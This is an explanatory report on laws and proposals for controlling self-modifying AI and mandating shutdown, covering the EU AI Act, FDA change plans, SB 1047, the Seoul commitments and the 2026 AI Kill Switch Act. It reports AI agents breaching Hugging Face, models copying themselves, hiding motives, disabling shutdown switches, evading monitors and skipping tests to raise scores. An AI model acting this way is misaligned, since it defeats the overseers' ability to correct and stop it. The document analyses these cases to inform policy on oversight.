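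Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

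Suppose a provider documents that its credit-scoring system will retrain every month on new repayment records, using the same inputs, and that it will keep each retrained version only if the error stays below a stated limit in every age group. Those monthly updates need no new assessment, but the system would need one if it began to screen tenants as well.

A provider probably cannot just describe its planned changes as "any change that passes our gate", because the documentation must set them out in detail and explain how the system will remain compliant. This would be hard to do for an agent that may rewrite any of its own code. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outside reviewer may never see even an unplanned change.

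The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, is stricter. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine generates while learning. A machine's emergency stop must work at all times and in every mode. These rules come close to requiring a control that the system can't defeat, but they cover robots and other machines, not office software.

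### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In guidance completed in December 2024, the FDA asks that plans for AI devices have three parts.

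A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of a program that reads signals from an intensive-care monitor and raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The figures below are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it must contain | Intensive-care example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, and whether people or software will put it into effect | Retrain the model every three months to reduce false alarms |
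| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update | Test on patients the model has never seen; detect at least 90% of episodes, with fewer than 6 false alarms per bed per day |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Fewer false alarms may mean more missed episodes, so the test sets a minimum for detection |

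Now suppose the manufacturer trains three new versions:

- Version A detects 91% of episodes and gives 4 false alarms a day. The manufacturer can release it without going back to the FDA.
- Version B gives only 2 false alarms but detects 88% of episodes. It is the kind of change the plan allows, but it fails the test, so the manufacturer must not release it.
- Version C passes the test, and the manufacturer also wants to advertise that it predicts instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan doesn't cover that claim, so the FDA has to review the change.

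A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol, or if the change gives the device a new intended use. The FDA also advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

The plan works much like a gate on self-modification, because somebody sets the criteria before seeing the candidate. It is narrower than most gates, though, because it rules out most changes before any testing. The Infinity Machine's gate allows any edit to the permitted files to be tested and relies on the tests to reject the bad ones. Narrowing the changes in advance limits what the device can become, but it also means that the tests only have to catch a few known kinds of failure.

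Under a change plan, the manufacturer proposes the change, runs the test and decides whether the result is good enough, and the FDA does not check each update before release. A well-placed gate avoids this weakness. Ren and colleagues warned against giving an agent this combination of roles, though a manufacturer, unlike an agent, faces legal liability and inspections. The guidance also allows software to apply updates automatically but does not specifically require that the device be unable to alter its own protocol or test data, a rule that would be essential for a device that learned on its own.

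### The shutdown clause in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers, before they began training, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". This meant stopping training, the model itself and every modified version the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would order a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers who used their machines to train or run such models.

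The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not set a standard for how well the shutdown control had to withstand interference from the model. One could argue that a developer does not have this ability if the model can block the switch, but a court would have had to decide.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to the bill covering models by size and cost, not to its shutdown clause. He wrote that this approach could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

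### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

The text does not require companies to build a kill switch, although some news reports called this commitment one. The promise covers what company managers will decide, so it hardly addresses whether a model could defeat the control. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties. Each company also sets its own thresholds, which makes the promise easier to keep.

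### The AI Kill Switch Act

Interest in mandatory kill switches revived after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Within days, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill in the House of Representatives (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The details below come from the sponsor's draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, ten days before they introduced it.

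The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. They would have to keep the ability to stop the system from running, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut it down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, during which an agent that changes itself twice a night could make 30 more changes.

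Several kinds of covered incident read like a list of the failures described in earlier sections:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction;
- hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions without permission;
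- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

Once the department decides that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded about its operation). The draft doesn't mention the harness. This is a serious omission for a self-improving agent, because the dangerous change may have been made there, in the prompts, memory or tools.

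The bill treats an attempt to defeat the switch as an incident to report, not as proof that the switch was badly designed. It requires no drills. The technical standards for shutdown would be voluntary and due 180 days after the bill became law, three months later than the binding rules. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models have been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling a switch. The bill would let the government respond to such behaviour but would do little to prevent it.

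The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "structured testing" and that covered systems are those offered to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. The test arguably ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) as taking place in a controlled environment. The limit to systems offered to others is harder to resolve by interpretation. A company could run a self-improving research agent entirely in-house, earn nothing from it directly, and arguably owe no duties for it. SB 1047 would have handled this case better because it had no revenue test and applied from the start of training.

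### Where the American proposals stand

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, the Republican senator John Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. A House bill with the same name followed on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling agents, according to McEachran.

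Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which may help such bills. But President Donald Trump has threatened to veto legislation led by Democrats, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

In California, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend by 16 November how the law could require a kill switch, two years after he vetoed such a requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order does not require a switch, and *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), a statement from his office, lists an emergency shutoff among the "proposals under consideration". In the same statement, Jason Goldman, one of the four expert advisers, describes the question as whether a model can be "reliably shut down", which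 is a more demanding test than whether its developer has a switch.

### Objections to a mandatory switch

A shutdown could halt every business that depends on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider the effect on critical infrastructure, as well as gentler steps such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust agents that developers can stop. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but Beall offers no figures. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that support doesn't show that the idea is cheap or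 workable.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li raised a different objection during the debate on SB 1047, that people might hesitate to build on a freely published model if its developer could switch it off. The bill's final text largely met this objection by applying the shutdown requirement only to copies under the developer's control.

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who triggers a kill switch, what it turns off and when that is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear that the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but it is less clear about when using the switch is justified. Under a literal reading, an agent that skips slow tests to improve its score is pursuing a goal its developer did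 not intend, so a large company might have to report many ordinary bugs. Requiring serious actual or likely harm would narrow the Act's scope, but it would also delay action against an agent that had only disabled its monitor.

The hardest part to write into law is what to turn off. Feldgoise and colleagues argue that different incidents need different switches. Blocking an account may stop a criminal who is misusing a model, while stopping an escaped agent may require several companies to act together. The bill's orders go only to the company that offers the system, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on the owners of the computers.

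A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes, or for other reasons unrelated to safety. Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department has five days to answer. If it doesn't answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the order stays in force unless the department or the court lifts it. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would owe the equivalent of that revenue after 25 days.

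Supporters can reply that the government has already shut down models through a procedure with fewer safeguards than the bill's. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode exposed enormous government power with no coherent standard for using it. The bill would supply a list of triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court. But it wouldn't repeal the export powers, so officials could still use them to avoid the new procedure.
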